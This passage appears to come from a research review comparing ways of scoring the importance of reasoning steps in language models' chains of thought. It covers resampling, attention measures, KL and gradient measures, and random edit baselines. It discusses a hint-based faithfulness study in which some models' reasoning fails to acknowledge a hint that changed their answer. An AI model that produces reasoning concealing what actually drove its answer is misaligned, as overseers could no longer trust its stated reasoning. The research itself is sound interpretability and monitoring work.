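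The entries for highest-scoring steps come from different models and tasks. They also use different statistics. Bogdan and colleagues averaged scores within each category, while Du and colleagues counted how often steps in each category were consequential.

The best-known disagreement is over calculations, which score highest under forced answers but lower than plans under resampling. Bogdan and colleagues used the same model and traces for both measures, so the disagreement must come from the methods.

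Self-checks score high on attention but low on counterfactual importance. The two can differ because receiver-head scores measure how much later sentences attend to a check, while counterfactual importance measures whether the final answer changes. In the page-number problem, the decision to recheck the hundreds place raised the chance of a later confirmation, "Correct. And for the tens place...", by 0.43, but the answer stayed wrong. The correlation of 0.22 between receiver-head scores and resampling also concerns effects on later sentences, so it doesn't show that attention identifies the sentences that change the answer.

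Du and colleagues found that self-checks and expressions of doubt were consequential more often than other steps in correct traces when the Qwen3 models answered without their long-reasoning mode. Self-checks may rank higher here than in Bogdan and colleagues' results because a paragraph can contain both the check and the correction. These shorter responses also contained few checks, so the estimates are less certain.

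The ranking of sentence types can change with the problems, even when the method and model stay the same. In Qwen3-1.7B's correct traces in long-reasoning mode, expressions of doubt were most often consequential on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, while calculations ranked first on the easier GSM8K. Statements of the final answer ranked second on AIME 2025 but near the bottom on AIME 2024. In legal reasoning, the influential sentences mainly recalled facts. Studies that use different problems can therefore produce different rankings even if their methods agree.

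The True Thinking Score gives no clear ranking by category. Calculations make up most of the low-scoring steps, but mathematical traces contain many calculations, so the average score for calculations could still be high. Zhao and colleagues' sorting rules also count any step with digits or an equation as a calculation unless it matches a more specific category, such as a check.

Two methods can agree on which categories of sentence matter most but differ on individual sentences. If both give planning sentences high scores, their scores will correlate across the whole trace, even if they rank those sentences differently. Correlations within each category would show whether the methods agree on more than the type of sentence.

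### When measures rank two models differently

None of these comparisons has a correct ranking to check against. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) tested several measures for whole chains of thought against an ordering established separately. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B graduate-level science questions with hints, and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Four language models judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. By this standard, Qwen3-8B was faithful in 89.4% of cases and the DeepSeek model in 54.3%.

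They then tested whether other measures would also rank Qwen3-8B as more faithful:

- Entropy is a separate model's uncertainty about the answer when it sees only the chain of thought. It should be lower for the more faithful model.
- Gradient shares divide the answer's sensitivity to small changes among the tokens. The more faithful model should have a larger share on the chain of thought and a smaller one on the prompt.
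- KL necessity is the change in the answer's distribution when the answer can't attend to the chain of thought. It should be larger for the more faithful model.

Entropy and both gradient shares ranked the models as expected. The difference in KL necessity was also statistically significant, but in the opposite direction. Overdetermination may explain this. The prompt contains the hinted answer, so a model that openly follows the hint in its reasoning can still get it from the prompt when the reasoning is blocked.

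Jia and colleagues also found that KL scores become unstable when the model is nearly certain of its answer. In a model they had trained to repair code, a related KL score rose and fell with the uncertainty of the answer, while the gradient share changed more smoothly. KL divergence is especially sensitive to small changes in probability near certainty. Changing a probability from 0.999 to 0.990 gives a divergence of about 0.0067 nats, roughly 40 times as much as an equal change from 0.500 to 0.509. Step scores that use KL divergence have the same sensitivity. Bogdan and colleagues partly avoid it by leaving out sentences that come after the answer has settled.

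The success of the gradient shares is weaker evidence than it looks. With only two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness has an even chance of ranking them correctly. The two shares also come from the same total, so when one rises the other usually falls, and they hardly count as separate successes. Length could produce the expected ordering too, because the shares add up sensitivity over tokens. If every token had equal sensitivity and the prompt had 200 tokens, a chain of 800 tokens would have 80% of the total and one of 3,800 would have 95%, ignoring the answer's tokens. The comparison also relies on whether the text mentions a hint, which isn't the same as whether the text influenced the answer.

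### When the edit changes the verdict

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, studied how much such verdicts depend on the edit. Most of their experiments concerned explanations that pick out important words in a short text, such as a film review. They kept the chosen words, edited the rest, and measured how well this preserved the model's prediction. They then repeated the test with 50 random word sets of the same size. The explanation's win rate is the share of random sets it beats.

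In 5 of 28 comparisons, switching between deleting the remaining words and replacing them with words from other examples moved the win rate across the paper's 55% threshold for positive evidence. The largest gap was for Llama-3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, where the win rate was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement. The same explanation therefore looked much better than random with deletion but slightly worse than random with replacement.

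A preliminary experiment in an appendix extends the method to reasoning steps, using 50 GSM8K problems and three models. The table gives necessity scores for edits to individual tokens and for edits to whole steps.

| Model | Tokens | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.13 | 0.80 |

The DeepSeek model seems to rely little on its reasoning when the unit is a token and heavily when the unit is a step. This is a reason to be careful when comparing studies that divide traces differently. Basu and Chakraborty present it as evidence that sensitivity to the type of edit persists at the level of steps, but the table compares two units rather than two ways of editing a step. To test whether the results depend on the type of edit, researchers would have to delete, alter and replace the same steps in the same traces, then compare the rankings.

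Their random baseline is also useful for steps. In 49 of their 120 step-level comparisons, which covered ten models and six tasks, the raw score for the effect of removing text passed its cutoff but the win rate over random removals did not. Removing almost anything can disturb a model, so removals need a random baseline for the same reason that edits need to be compared with paraphrases.

### How few traces the comparisons cover

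The correlations between resampling, suppression and receiver heads come from one model and ten problems of intermediate difficulty, so they provide little evidence about easy problems or ones the model nearly always fails. Bogdan and colleagues repeated the resampling and receiver-head analyses with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but not the attention-suppression analysis, so there is no Llama figure to compare with the 0.20 correlation.

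Outside mathematics, the legal-reasoning project compared observed attention with resampling in only five cases. Zhao and colleagues tested the True Thinking Score on many more models, and on commonsense questions as well as mathematics, but reported no correlation with resampling or attention suppression, so their results don't show whether a step that seems decorative when numbers are altered also has little effect when the model rewrites it.

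Compute is one obstacle to larger comparisons. Resampling every sentence of 100 traces as long as Bogdan and colleagues' would take about 3 billion tokens. Researchers could instead resample a random tenth of the sentences in each trace and apply the methods that need less compute to the same sentences. That would take about 600 million tokens, because each chosen sentence needs rollouts both with and without it.
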